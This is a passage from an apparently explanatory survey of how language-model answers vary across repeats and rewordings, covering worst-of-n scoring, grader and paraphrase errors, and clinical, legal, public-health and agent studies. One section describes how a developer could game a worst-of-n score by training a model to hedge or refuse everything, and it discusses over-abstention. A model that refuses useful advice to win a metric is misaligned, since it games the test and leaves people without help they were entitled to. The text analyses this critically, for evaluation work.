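Sometimes the test contains every question that matters, such as the full list of absolute prohibitions in a prescribing guideline. The evaluator then doesn't need to generalise to other questions, and collecting more answers per question can make the estimate as precise as needed. More answers per question are also the only way to find out which questions are unreliable. Milletarì and Kundu tested a model on 104 banking-support tasks before and after further training. The observed success rate changed on 97 tasks, but only 46 of those changes were too large to attribute to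 chance.

When an evaluator compares two models, both can answer the same questions. Taking the difference between the models on each question and averaging those differences cancels out much of the effect of easy and hard questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025, not the Wang of the clinical questions) found that the noise left after this pairing usually comes more from the answers than from the questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically had to differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable. Pairing reduced that to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging many answers reduced it to between 2 and 4. An evaluator comparing two models may therefore gain more from extra answers than the table suggests.

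Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the noise. Miller considers true-or-false questions with success rates spread evenly between one third and one. At temperature zero, the model would always give its more probable answer, so it would always get three quarters of the questions right and the rest wrong. The average score would rise from 67% to 75%, and the variance between questions would become about five times as large. A worst-of-n score would be distorted more, because it measures the variation between answers that temperature zero removes. The all-correct rate would also be 75%, whatever the number of answers, and would not reflect the answers users get at the normal temperature.

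### How many answers are enough

Broadwater tested four models on about 90 prompts that asked for harmful or otherwise risky help. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at temperature zero, and estimates of the failure rate settled after roughly 20 to 50 answers per prompt. Further answers reduced the uncertainty only slowly. Broadwater suggests adding answers until the estimate stops moving, instead of fixing a number in advance.

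That range is better suited to estimating an average over many prompts than the failure rate of any single prompt. If one prompt has a failure rate of 5%, an estimate from 50 answers has a standard error of about three percentage points. A prompt that fails 1% of the time produces no failures in 50 answers about 61% of the time, so the estimate can stay at zero and look settled even though the prompt sometimes fails. When an evaluator has seen no failures in N answers, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/N (with 95% confidence), so showing that a prompt fails less than once in a thousand takes about 3,000 answers with no failures.

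The definition of a failure can matter more than the number of answers. Broadwater estimated failure rates of 5.4% for Gemma 3N and 1.3% for GPT-OSS-20B when counting only harmful output, a ratio of about four. The ratio rose to eleven when answers that should have been refusals also counted, because Gemma often complied with requests it should have declined. It fell to 2.5 when incoherent text was added, because GPT-OSS produced gibberish in about 6% of its answers. The estimates use 9,000 answers per model, so sampling noise explains little of the difference between definitions.

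### Grader mistakes accumulate

If a model never gives a bad answer but the grader wrongly fails 2% of good ones, the model's measured average is 98%, which is close to the truth. Its measured worst-of-ten score is 0.98^10, or about 82%, because one mistaken fail among the ten answers fails the question. If the grader wrongly fails 5% of good answers, the average is 95% and the worst-of-ten score is about 60%. These scores can't distinguish the perfect model from a correctly graded one that gives bad answers 5% of the time on every question.

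A grader can also pass a bad answer, which raises the score, but this rarely offsets the effect of failing good ones. A reliable model gives many good answers and few bad ones, so the grader has far more chances to fail a good answer than to pass a bad one. Suppose p = 0.99 on every question, and the grader fails 2% of good answers and passes 20% of bad ones. The true worst-of-ten score is 0.90, but the measured score is 0.75.

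This arithmetic assumes that the grader errs at random from answer to answer. A grader might instead misjudge the same 2% of questions every time, perhaps because the answer key is wrong. The perfect model would then score 0.98 however many answers the evaluator collected, because these errors don't accumulate as random ones do.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how common errors in an answer key may be. It tests AI agents on auditing hospital records, for example to decide whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. The reference verdicts came from a majority vote of three AI systems. Clinicians reviewed a sample and agreed with 64 of 70 verdicts, or 91%. They agreed with all 46 of the unanimous verdicts but only 18 of the 24 that had split two to one. Two clinicians who separately reviewed a smaller set agreed with each other 80% of the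 time. An evaluator could therefore make a worst-of-n score less sensitive to errors in the key by reporting disputed questions separately.

An evaluator can find out how much of a grader's error is random by having it grade the same answers again. Chatrath and colleagues do this with a panel of model graders, and send criteria back to experts for revision if the grades keep changing.

Regrading failed answers also reduces grading errors and takes little extra work. If a second, independent grader checks every failed answer, and only answers that both graders fail count as failures, a 2% rate of mistaken fails drops to 0.04%. The perfect model's worst-of-ten score then rises from 0.82 to above 0.99. But regrading only the failures can never lower a score. If each grader passes 10% of bad answers, the two-grader rule passes 19% of them. The evaluator should therefore check a sample of the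 passes as well. Using the same model as the second grader reduces only random errors, since the model will tend to repeat any systematic ones.

People can do the second check without reading every answer. With 300 questions and ten answers each, a grader that wrongly fails 2% of a perfect model's answers would leave a clinician about 60 of the 3,000 answers to read. For a worst-of-n score with graded marks, the clinician can start with the lowest-marked answer to each question and move to the next lowest only if the first mark is wrong.

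The evaluator can also correct the score itself when the error rates are known. Let a be the share of good answers that the grader fails and b the share of bad answers that it passes. If b is zero and the errors are random, the measured all-correct rate is the true one multiplied by (1 − a)^k, so dividing by that factor recovers the true rate. If b isn't zero, the evaluator replaces each mark y, which is 0 or 1, with

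(y − b) / (1 − a − b)

The evaluator then multiplies the corrected marks within each set of k answers and averages the products over all the sets. On average, the result equals the true all-correct rate.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of a. Suppose experts check 1,000 good answers and find that the grader failed 20 of them. The estimate is 2%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1.1% to 2.9%. At k = 10, the factor (1 − a)^k then lies between 0.89 and 0.75, so the corrected score is uncertain by many points. The same uncertainty about a changes the mean by less than one point either way.

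### Faulty paraphrases accumulate too

Rewording a question may change its right answer, which adds another source of error to a worst-of-n score over paraphrases. The human check by Faghih and colleagues suggests that 2 to 8% of carefully filtered paraphrases change the right answer. At those rates, between 10 and 34% of sets of five contain at least one such paraphrase (1 − 0.98^5 and 1 − 0.92^5).

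A faulty paraphrase does not always cause a fail, since the original answer may still be acceptable for the new question. If half of faulty paraphrases do cause a fail, a perfect model would lose between 5 and 18 points on a worst-of-five score. The loss falls on models that adjust their answers when the meaning of the question changes. If a rewording turns "Can I take these together?" into "Can I take these on the same day?", a model that answers the new question correctly may be marked wrong, while a model that repeats its original answer passes.

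Grader errors lower the score further. If 4% of paraphrases cause a mistaken fail and the grader also fails 2% of good answers, a perfect model scores about 0.74 on five paraphrases. Here too, a person can concentrate on the failures, reading the wording behind each failed answer before the answer itself. If a wording is faulty, the evaluator should remove it for every model, including those that passed. Otherwise the comparison would depend on which model's failures someone happened to inspect.

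### Choosing n

In the earlier three-model example, model B's all-correct rate is 75% for any number of answers, while model A's falls from 64% for two answers to 11% for ten and 1% for twenty. A company selling B could therefore widen its reported lead by choosing a larger number of answers.

A count of questions with at least one failure has the same weakness, because collecting more answers can raise the count but never lower it. Broadwater reports that for all four models the share of prompts without any failure was lower with repeated sampling than with three answers each, but that share could not have risen under a fixed definition of failure.

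In their study of agents that place clinical orders, Bellibatlu and colleagues deal with this by also reporting pairwise disagreement, the share of pairs of runs that differ. At the near-greedy temperature, the Llama model's orders differed at least once in five runs on 11 (52%) of the 21 tasks where it placed any order. Pairwise disagreement averaged 33%. The 52% figure would tend to grow with ten runs, but pairwise disagreement estimates the same quantity whether there are three runs or ten. For right-or-wrong advice, the all-correct rate at k = 2 has the same advantage, since any evaluator with two or more answers per question can estimate it.

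If nobody knows how many answers a person will receive, the evaluator should at least choose n before seeing the results. Publishing c and N for every question is better still, because readers can then compute the score for any n up to N.

### Raising the minimum by saying less

A developer can improve a worst-of-n score without improving the advice. Suppose each answer from a useful model has an 80% chance of scoring 0.8 and a 20% chance of scoring 0.2 because it leaves out something important. A second model always tells the person to ask a professional and always scores 0.45. The useful model has the higher average, 0.68, but its expected worst score across five independent answers is about 0.40, which is below the second model's. If the grader checks only for dangerous statements, a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score.

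A model could score well on Broadwater's test by refusing every prompt, because the test counts a refusal as the correct response. This rule is reasonable for requests for harmful help, but applying it to ordinary questions about medicines would reward a model for refusing to give useful advice.

Chatrath and colleagues use two rates that reveal such behaviour. In their benchmark, some cases have a definite answer and others don't, because the records are incomplete or the medical evidence is ambiguous. The over-abstention rate is the share of definite cases on which a system declines to decide, and the over-commitment rate is the share of undecidable cases on which it decides anyway. All 16 systems they tested had a higher over-commitment rate than over-abstention rate, so excessive caution was not the main problem. But those systems had not been trained to maximise a worst-of-n score, and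 a developer who trained for one would have a reason to make them abstain more.

Reporting the mean alongside the minimum is a simpler safeguard. A model that hedges on every question will score almost the same on both, and both scores will be low if the rubric gives enough credit for useful content.

### Alternatives to the minimum

The minimum usually falls as the batch grows, until it reaches the worst answer the model can give. A low percentile has a fixed value to estimate. The tenth percentile of a question's marks is the mark that nine tenths of its answers reach or exceed, and collecting more answers only makes the estimate more precise. For right-or-wrong answers, however, the tenth percentile only shows whether the chance of a right answer is above 0.9, so a question that fails 11% of the time scores the same as one that always fails. It is also hard to estimate from small batches,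 and with ten answers it differs little from the minimum.

Unlike the percentile, the mean of the worst tenth reflects how bad the worst answers are. With 50 answers to a question, the evaluator averages the five lowest marks. Risk managers in finance call this measure expected shortfall and use it for the average loss in the worst cases. If answers are marked 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and there are many of them, a question answered wrongly 5% of the time scores 0.5, and one answered wrongly 10% of the time or more scores zero.

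The mean of the worst tenth of answers is also less sensitive to grading mistakes than the minimum. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of good answers, a perfect model that gives 50 answers scores about 0.80 on this measure and 0.36 on the minimum. An error of 0.20 is still serious, so the grades still need checking, but the error doesn't grow as the evaluator collects more answers.

Plotting the worst-of-k score for every k from one to N avoids having to choose a single k. Wang and colleagues draw such curves for medical models, and Zhang and colleagues give the figures for theirs: 77.5% for one answer, 71.0% for two, 64.4% for four, 58.1% for eight and 52.6% for sixteen. A steep early drop means many questions have middling success rates, while a flat curve means the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong on each question. The curve is least reliable at its right-hand end. When k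 equals N, each question has only one set of answers to count, so one mistaken grade can remove the question's whole contribution.

A curve cannot show whether a model's answers vary or repeat the same error, so Chatrath and colleagues also report how often all attempts at a case reach the same verdict, right or wrong. Subtracting the all-correct rate from this figure gives the share of cases on which the model reaches the same wrong verdict every time.

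### Estimating beyond the answers collected

The set-counting formula gives no estimate when k is larger than N. To estimate those cases, an evaluator has to assume something about how success rates are distributed. A simple Bayesian method starts by treating every value of p as equally likely, then updates on the observed answers. After eight right answers out of ten, the expected chance that the next five are all right is 0.29. After ten out of ten it is 0.69, whereas the set-counting formula gives 1.

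Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, estimate the distribution from the test itself. They assume that the success rates of all the questions follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, or a mixture of up to four of them. They choose the curve that best fits the observed counts. For a single beta distribution with parameters α and β, the all-correct rate for any k is

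B(α + k, β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, a standard mathematical function that most statistical software can compute.

Tironi and colleagues tested the method on contest mathematics and graduate-level science questions, with 80 recorded answers to each. They predicted the all-correct rate for 60 answers from only ten. Raising each observed success rate to the 60th power gave predictions that were off by 12 points on average, while the fitted distribution was off by about 5. When an evaluator already has at least k answers per question, they recommend the set-counting formula, which was more accurate than their own method in every such comparison.

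A small test gives imprecise estimates. With 30 problems and five answers to each, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide, partly because they allow for the problems being only a sample. The intervals also assume that the beta curve is about the right shape. Five answers per question, on any number of questions, can reveal the all-correct rate only for up to five answers, and two distributions that agree on those rates may differ at 60. The prediction for 60 therefore depends on the assumed shape. The curve was about right in these records, especially for the 3,600 science questions, but advice may behave differently if a few questions have rare but serious failures that a smooth curve misses.

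The same approach can estimate how scores vary across wordings. Tironi and colleagues used data from PromptEval, a 2024 method that estimates the distribution of a model's benchmark scores across many prompt templates from only some combinations of template and question. On a general-knowledge test with 300 combinations observed, their estimated distribution was off by 3.7 points on average, compared with 8.5 for the simpler PromptEval model. A version of PromptEval that also used information about the prompts' text did better on some of the tests. A developer can use such a distribution to find a low percentile, such as the score that 95% of templates exceed, without running every template in full. Each template's score is an average over the whole benchmark, so the method doesn't show which wording of a particular question would draw a dangerous answer.

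## Experiments that repeat the same question

When an evaluator repeats a question word for word, any difference between the answers comes from sampling or rounding. Several studies have done this with clinical, legal and public-health questions. Some find that models often contradict themselves, while one finds that their answers hardly differ in meaning. Much of this apparent conflict comes from how each study decides whether two answers differ.

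### Ten answers to each clinical question

Wang and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the medicines example. They repeated 60 questions, two for each of the 30 criteria in their full benchmark, CSEDB. The criteria include catching a fatal drug interaction, calculating a dose and planning follow-up. Six models answered each question ten times at a temperature of 1. One was MedGPT, a medical model from the Beijing company Medlinker. The others were general models from 2025: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

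MedGPT's score for the worst of ten answers was about a third lower than its score for a single answer. It averaged about 0.9 on the whole benchmark, so its worst-of-ten score was probably near 0.6. DeepSeek-R1's worst-answer score was between 0.6 and 0.8 for up to three answers and about 0.4 for ten, while o3's fell to about 0.4 with only five. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B scored two-thirds lower on the worst of ten answers than on a single answer.

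A model doesn't have to fail often to lose this much. Suppose answers are simply right or wrong, and a model always fails some questions but answers each of the others correctly with probability p. Scoring it on the worst of ten answers instead of a single answer then multiplies its score by p^9. Under these assumptions, a failure rate of about 4% on the questions it can usually answer would produce MedGPT's loss of about a third of its score, and a rate of about 12% would produce the two-thirds loss for Gemini and Qwen. These estimates are rough because more than half of the criteria use graded marks.

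The worst-of-ten scores also ignore severity. Wang and colleagues weight each question from one to five by clinical risk in the benchmark's main results. But their worst-of-k score is an unweighted average over the 60 questions, so a missed fatal interaction lowers it no more than a poor follow-up plan does.

The comparison between models warrants caution. Nine of the study's authors, including the first, work for Medlinker, whose model came out well ahead. DeepSeek-R1 graded all the answers, including its own. Random grading mistakes, which accumulate over ten answers, could also account for part of the falls.

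The study doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored so low. The model averaged below 0.1 on ten of the 30 criteria, including 0.01 on fatal drug interactions, while no other model averaged below 0.19 on any criterion. Ignorance of medicine seems unlikely to cause such a large gap. Replies that were cut off, refusals or a format that the grader couldn't read would all produce scores like these. Claude's worst-of-ten score was below 0.1, but its average over the 30 criteria was only about 0.17, so the score had little room to fall and the low minimum is poor evidence of instability.

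The questions were in Chinese and each allowed only one reply, so the models could not ask the patient for missing information. Even so, this is the most direct evidence here that clinical advice can score well on average but much lower in the worst case.

### Errors that come back every time

Chatrath and colleagues repeated their audits of hospital records three times on 148 cases. Each of the five systems combined a model with software for searching the records and had to choose one of four verdicts: yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous.

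| Model | Average of three runs | Right all three times | Right at least once | Same wrong verdict all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.7% | 64.2% | 82.4% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.8% | 63.5% | 80.4% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.3% | 59.5% | 79.7% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.6% | 48.0% | 72.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 60.8% | 82.4% | 15.5% |

The all-correct rates are 8 to 13 points below the averages, a much smaller drop than chance alone would cause if every case were equally hard. Claude Opus 4.8 was right all three times on 64% of cases, wrong all three times on 18%, and switched between right and wrong on the remaining 18%. If every case had been equally hard, chance alone would have made it right all three times on only 38%.

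When a system got a case wrong in every run, it usually gave the same wrong verdict each time. This was true of 93% of such cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 69% for GPT-5.5, the lowest share among the five systems. Agreement between runs was therefore weak evidence that a verdict was right. When all three verdicts matched, they were wrong between 18% and 30% of the time, depending on the system.

One case from the main benchmark, which 16 systems each audited once, suggests how such errors arise. A patient with liver disease had fluid in the abdomen, but nobody had taken a sample of it, so the records could neither confirm nor rule out an infection. Thirteen systems gave a definite verdict anyway, and seven of those treated infection as ruled out without any test result. A system that fails to check for a test result once may well fail to do so on every run. More reasoning didn't solve the problem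 in general, either. On the 148 cases, Claude Opus 4.8 got 71.6% right at its lowest effort setting and 72.3% at its highest, where it generated 72% more tokens.

Some of the repeated errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since clinicians disagreed with about 9% of the reference verdicts they reviewed. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the three votes behind those verdicts, working from fuller instructions, which may have helped them get the three highest averages in the table. An unusually large share of the 148 cases can't be settled from the records, and each system had its lowest all-correct rate on one of the two kinds of unsettled case, so the rates would probably be higher on an ordinary mix of cases.

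### Different wrong orders with the same mark

A right-or-wrong mark can also hide variation. As well as the benchmark's pass-or-fail results, Bellibatlu and colleagues compared the orders that their two small models placed in a simulated patient-record system. In the full experiment, each model did 50 tasks five times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 1,000 runs.

At a temperature of 0.7, Llama-3.1-8B placed an order at least once on 43 of the tasks, and its orders differed between runs on all 43. It ordered something in some runs and nothing in others on 26 tasks, and it changed the clinical content, such as the dose, the medicine or the value it recorded, on 28. Yet the benchmark gave the same result all five times on 22 of the 43 tasks, nearly always a fail, so neither the average nor the all-correct rate would show that the model had failed in different ways.

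The average can also stay nearly the same while behaviour changes. When the researchers raised the temperature for Qwen3-4B from 0.05 to 0.7, its pass rate fell from 31% to 30%, but the number of tasks on which its orders differed rose from three to ten, out of 20 on which it ordered anything.

Some seemingly minor differences between runs would matter in a hospital. In repeated runs of the same task, the agent sometimes sent an order to different addresses on the record server. When the researchers sent an identical order to both addresses, the server created it at one and rejected it at the other. The benchmark returns a success message in either case, so the agent has no reason to try again.

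These are weak models, compressed to run on a single consumer graphics card, and they passed between 18% and 31% of runs. When the researchers reran the Qwen model at higher numerical precision, all ten tasks with differing orders still had them, but no orders were misdirected and more were missing. They found no task that a model passed five times while substantially changing what it ordered. The experiment therefore shows that models can fail inconsistently, but not whether a strong model would give materially different advice on questions it always gets right.

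### Legal questions with two defensible answers

Rounding and similar effects can change an answer's conclusion, as well as its phrasing, when the question is finely balanced. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) used 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. They had a model summarise each case in three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed because the tested models had probably seen the originals in training. They then asked three models from 2024 which party should win, 20 times per case, at temperature zero.

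Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed sides at least once on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, which only ran at a temperature of 1, changed sides on 14 of the 50 cases it received. The models wrote a long legal analysis before choosing, so a small early difference could grow. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest rounding and differences between servers as causes, but they could not test this because the models' workings are private.

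Like any count of cases in which something happened at least once, these percentages depend on how many answers were collected. For GPT-4o and Gemini, a disproportionate number of the unstable cases had very few dissenting answers. If one answer in 20 dissents on average, an evaluator who collected five answers instead of 20 would see a dissenting answer only 23% of the time.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same answer all 20 times on 89% of the cases, but its answers matched the court's decision only 52.9% of the time. The share of cases on which all 20 answers matched the court must therefore lie between 43% and 52%. GPT-4o was far less stable but matched the court slightly more often, 53.9% of the time.

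But the court's decision is a poor standard of correctness here, since even the judges disagreed. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis, only the same arguments weighed differently. One case depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, and all three models sometimes concluded that it did and sometimes that it didn't.

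If both conclusions are defensible, a worst-of-n score that marks one of them wrong depends more on the answer key than on the quality of the model's advice. The real fault may be that each answer picks a winner without telling the client how close the question is. A grader could check for this by requiring answers to explain that the case could go either way. A model that picked the same party 20 times without that warning would then fail all 20 times. The experiment could not test whether the model would give the warning, because it forced a choice between two parties.

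An evaluator could not use one model to find the close questions and assume that the other models' answers would vary on the same ones. All three models were unstable on only 24 of the 500 cases, about twice as many as expected by chance. The correlations between their stability scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.18.

The researchers chose hard cases on purpose, so the rates say little about routine questions such as how much notice a landlord must give.

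### Why the bird-flu answers looked so consistent

Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) report the contrary result in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*. They took 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu from Reddit discussions, such as whether thoroughly cooked meat from infected poultry is safe to eat. Both models answered each question 30 times at a temperature of 1. They also answered each question 30 times under each of five framings that told them how to reason, for example by comparing possible explanations or by updating a prior belief. This produced 5,400 answers in total.

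To compare answers, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector). Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The researchers added one to the cosine and halved the result to get a score from 0 to 1.

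| Model | Same question repeated | Across the five framings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.932 | 0.962 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.968 | 0.966 |

The rescaling makes the scores higher than the underlying cosines. On this scale, two unrelated texts score 0.5, and GPT-5's 0.932 corresponds to a cosine of 0.864.

A high score can also hide a reversed recommendation. Suppose one answer concludes that the cooked meat is safe and another that it isn't. Both will probably discuss cooking temperatures, how the virus spreads and how to handle raw poultry, so they may share nearly every word except the one that reverses the conclusion. An embedding summarises the whole text, so a single sentence can have little influence on it. The main analysis made this more likely because the researchers first removed common English words such as "the" and "of", and standard lists of these words often include "no" and "not".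 They repeated the analysis with the common words left in, which avoids that problem, but the recommendation is still only a small part of the text.

Averaging makes a reversed recommendation even harder to detect. If three of 30 answers reversed the recommendation, only 81 of the 435 pairs would contain one answer of each kind. Even if each of those pairs scored 0.05 lower than the rest, the question's average would fall by less than 0.01. Scores varied much more than that between questions, and GPT-5's ranged from 0.87 to 0.967.

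Another problem is that the scores across framings can't be compared directly with the scores for repeated questions. For repeated questions, the researchers compared single answers, but for framings they first averaged the vectors of the 30 answers to each framing and then compared the five averages. Averaging removes most of the random variation between answers, and Dalla Pria and colleagues acknowledge that this may raise the score. GPT-5's higher score across framings therefore doesn't show that its answers were more alike when the instructions changed than when they stayed the same.

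The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Let c be the average cosine between single answers to one wording. If framing made no difference at all, two averages of n answers each would have a cosine of about

c / (c + (1 − c)/n)

With c = 0.864 and n = 30, this is 0.995, or 0.997 after rescaling, but GPT-5 scored 0.962. For Gemini, the corresponding figures are 0.999 and 0.966. So the framings did shift both models' answers, although the table seems to show otherwise. If answers vary as much within each framing as they do for the original question, single answers to different framings would score about 0.90 for GPT-5 and 0.94 for Gemini, both about 0.03 below the model's score for repeating the question.

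That shift doesn't necessarily mean the advice changed. The framings ask for different styles of reasoning, and GPT-5's average response grew from 1,586 tokens to 2,580. The study establishes that both models discuss much the same matters each time someone asks about bird flu. To find out whether they recommend the same thing, a grader would have to compare the recommendations in each answer. The researchers name an expert review of accuracy as a next step. The result is therefore compatible with the clinical and legal ones. Two opposite answers to one of the legal questions might also have looked nearly identical by this measure, since they would discuss the same facts, statute and arguments.

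### Customer-service agents and the Princeton study

The all-correct rate came from τ-bench, which gives an agent a simulated customer, a database and a set of company rules. The agent must talk to the customer and make the right changes, such as issuing a refund or changing a booking. A later audit found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. Such errors can distort a measure of consistency, because an agent that does a wrongly marked task properly every time will fail it every time and look perfectly consistent.

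Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, used the 26 airline tasks that survived the audit, along with 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that search the web and work with files. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

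(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Given enough runs, model A from the earlier three-model example, with p = 0.8 on every question, would score 0.36, while model B, whose results never vary, would score 1.

With only five runs, the formula's scores are too high on average. A task with a true success rate of one half should score 0, but p̂ can never be one half in five runs, and the average score is 0.20. An evaluator can remove this bias by taking the share of pairs of runs that had the same result, doubling it and subtracting one. The corrected score is closely related to the pairwise disagreement that Bellibatlu and colleagues report for orders.

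Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues also combine their measures into an overall reliability score. That score improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases, rising moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

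This finding is limited evidence about answers, because outcome consistency makes up only one ninth of the overall score. Other parts measure whether the agent takes the same steps in the same order, how well it handles software faults, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and whether its costs vary, which matters little to someone asking about two medicines.

Consistency can also fall when a model gets better. If an agent used to fail a task every time and now succeeds in four runs out of five, its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.36. The formula is designed to separate consistency from accuracy, so readers need the success rate to interpret a low score. The drop is a problem for a business that wants to know in advance which requests an agent can handle, but a person who would otherwise have received bad advice every time still benefits from the improvement.

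The study's measure of rewording has a similar limitation. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task, and the score is the agent's accuracy on the paraphrases divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Because the division comes after averaging over tasks, gains on some tasks can hide losses on others. An agent that solves one task only in its original wording and another only when reworded would score 1, even though the wording decides both outcomes. The score therefore shows whether rewording lowers average accuracy, but not how much an individual user's result depends on their choice of words. Even so, sensitivity to rewording varied a good deal between models, while most of them performed well despite simulated software faults.

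A program can usually check the result of an agent task, such as whether the right passenger got the right refund, so an all-correct rate has a definite meaning that it often lacks for advice. But the rates measured on agent tasks don't carry over to advice. An agent may take dozens of steps, and if each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time and any failure ruins the run, only 82% of runs succeed. A single reply about two medicines has fewer places to go wrong. On the other hand, an agent that gets an error message can try again, whereas a chatbot that recommends too high a dose gets no such message.

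Rabanser and colleagues argue that an unreliable agent is more tolerable when a person reviews its work before it takes effect, as programmers do with code. Advice always passes through a person first, unlike refunds that an agent issues unsupervised, but how much safer that makes it depends on the reader. A pharmacist has a good chance of spotting a wrong answer about a drug interaction, but a patient who asked because they didn't know has very little to check it against.

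## Experiments that reword the question

Repeating a question word for word tests only one wording, so it cannot reveal another wording that always gets a bad answer. To find one, an evaluator has to reword the question and show that its meaning stayed the same.

### Thirteen models and several wordings of each question

Faghih and colleagues took their questions from four benchmarks, none of which contains requests for advice. SimpleQA consists of questions with short factual answers, TruthfulQA of questions that invite a popular misconception, GSM8K of school-level math word problems, and MATH-500 of harder math problems.

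GPT-4.1-mini wrote each paraphrase in response to a hint to change either the question's structure (by reordering the clauses, for example) or its tone (by making it casual or polite). After the filtering described earlier, each GSM8K problem had about eight paraphrases. Thirteen models then answered every wording under greedy decoding.

Four of the 13 models also graded the factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A grade counted only if at least three of the four agreed. The results for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA cover 405 of the 511 questions, probably because the graders disagreed about the rest.

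| GPT-4.1 on | Original wording | Average over wordings | Majority | Every wording right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 38.4% | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 75.1% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 93.6% | 70.0% | 96.5% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 90.9% | 84.6% or 88.1% | 96.5% |

On TruthfulQA, the first three scores are within three points of each other, but the all-correct rate is 18 points below the score for the original wording. GPT-4.1 answered about 27% of the questions correctly in some wordings but not in others.

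The paper reports all-correct rates for mathematics in two tables, and the figures don't match. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the rate is 70.0% in one table and 87.2% in the other. Only the lower figure fits the paper's disagreement rates. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of the problems in their original wording, and its results differed between wordings on 25.9% of those, which leaves about 70% that it solved in every wording. For MATH-500, the two figures are closer, but neither exactly fits the disagreement rates.

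Across all 13 models, rewording usually changed average accuracy by no more than five points, and never by more than 7.3. Yet the majority verdict differed from the verdict on the original wording for up to 23% of questions. Average accuracy changed less because gains and losses partly cancelled out. When GPT-4.1's majority answers replaced its original ones on TruthfulQA, 4.4% of questions went from right to wrong and 3.2% from wrong to right, a net loss of about one point. Faghih and colleagues argue that memorisation of the original wording of public tests cannot fully explain the changes, because rewording also corrected many wrong answers.

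The most extreme case is the smaller model Qwen 3 1.7B, which scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both with the original wording and by majority, although the verdict changed on 23% of the questions. Only about half of those changes were into or out of the correct category. The rest were between a wrong answer and no answer. An all-correct rate does not reflect these changes because it counts both as failures, but the difference can matter. Someone asking about two medicines may ring a pharmacist if they get no answer, but may not if they get a wrong one.

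Some of the instability in mathematics probably comes from the paraphrases. On GSM8K, the average over wordings was three to six points below the original score for all 13 models, strong or weak. Such a uniform drop suggests that some paraphrases changed the problem. Agreement in the human check of the paraphrases was also lowest on this set, at 92%. Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. The share of problems on which the majority contradicted the original result fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and halved for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed at about 13% for GPT-3.5. The main conclusions hold under the stricter check, as Faghih and colleagues report, but faulty paraphrases may account for a third to a half of these contradictions in the best models.

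### Size and reasoning

Six of the 13 models were versions of Qwen 3, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The researchers ran each with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning at length before answering. Without reasoning, the share of TruthfulQA questions that a model got right in every wording rose from 8.5% for the smallest model to 44.1% for the largest. With reasoning, the largest reached 69.8%.

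That improvement reflects greater consistency across wordings as well as higher accuracy. Of the questions that the 32-billion-parameter model got right in the original wording, it got 68% right in every wording without reasoning and 85% with reasoning. The comparison is approximate because the two runs cover partly different questions, 388 in one and 275 in the other.

Reasoning did not help where the model lacked the facts. On SimpleQA, the same model got only about 4% of questions right with or without reasoning, and the share of verdicts that changed between the original wording and the majority rose from 15% without reasoning to 20.5% with it. With so few right answers, nearly all of these changes must be between a wrong answer and no answer.

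Faghih and colleagues also tried using paraphrases to improve answers, by telling models to reword each question several times before answering it. Six of seven models then got more SimpleQA questions right. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer far less often. For advice, the added wrong answers would outweigh the added correct ones. GPT-4.1 gained about two percentage points in correct answers with almost no increase in wrong ones.

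All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced most of them. The effects of size and reasoning suggest that current models would be steadier, though not perfectly so. Even the 32-billion-parameter model with reasoning on had an all-correct rate 12 points below its ordinary TruthfulQA score.

### Medical questions and newer models

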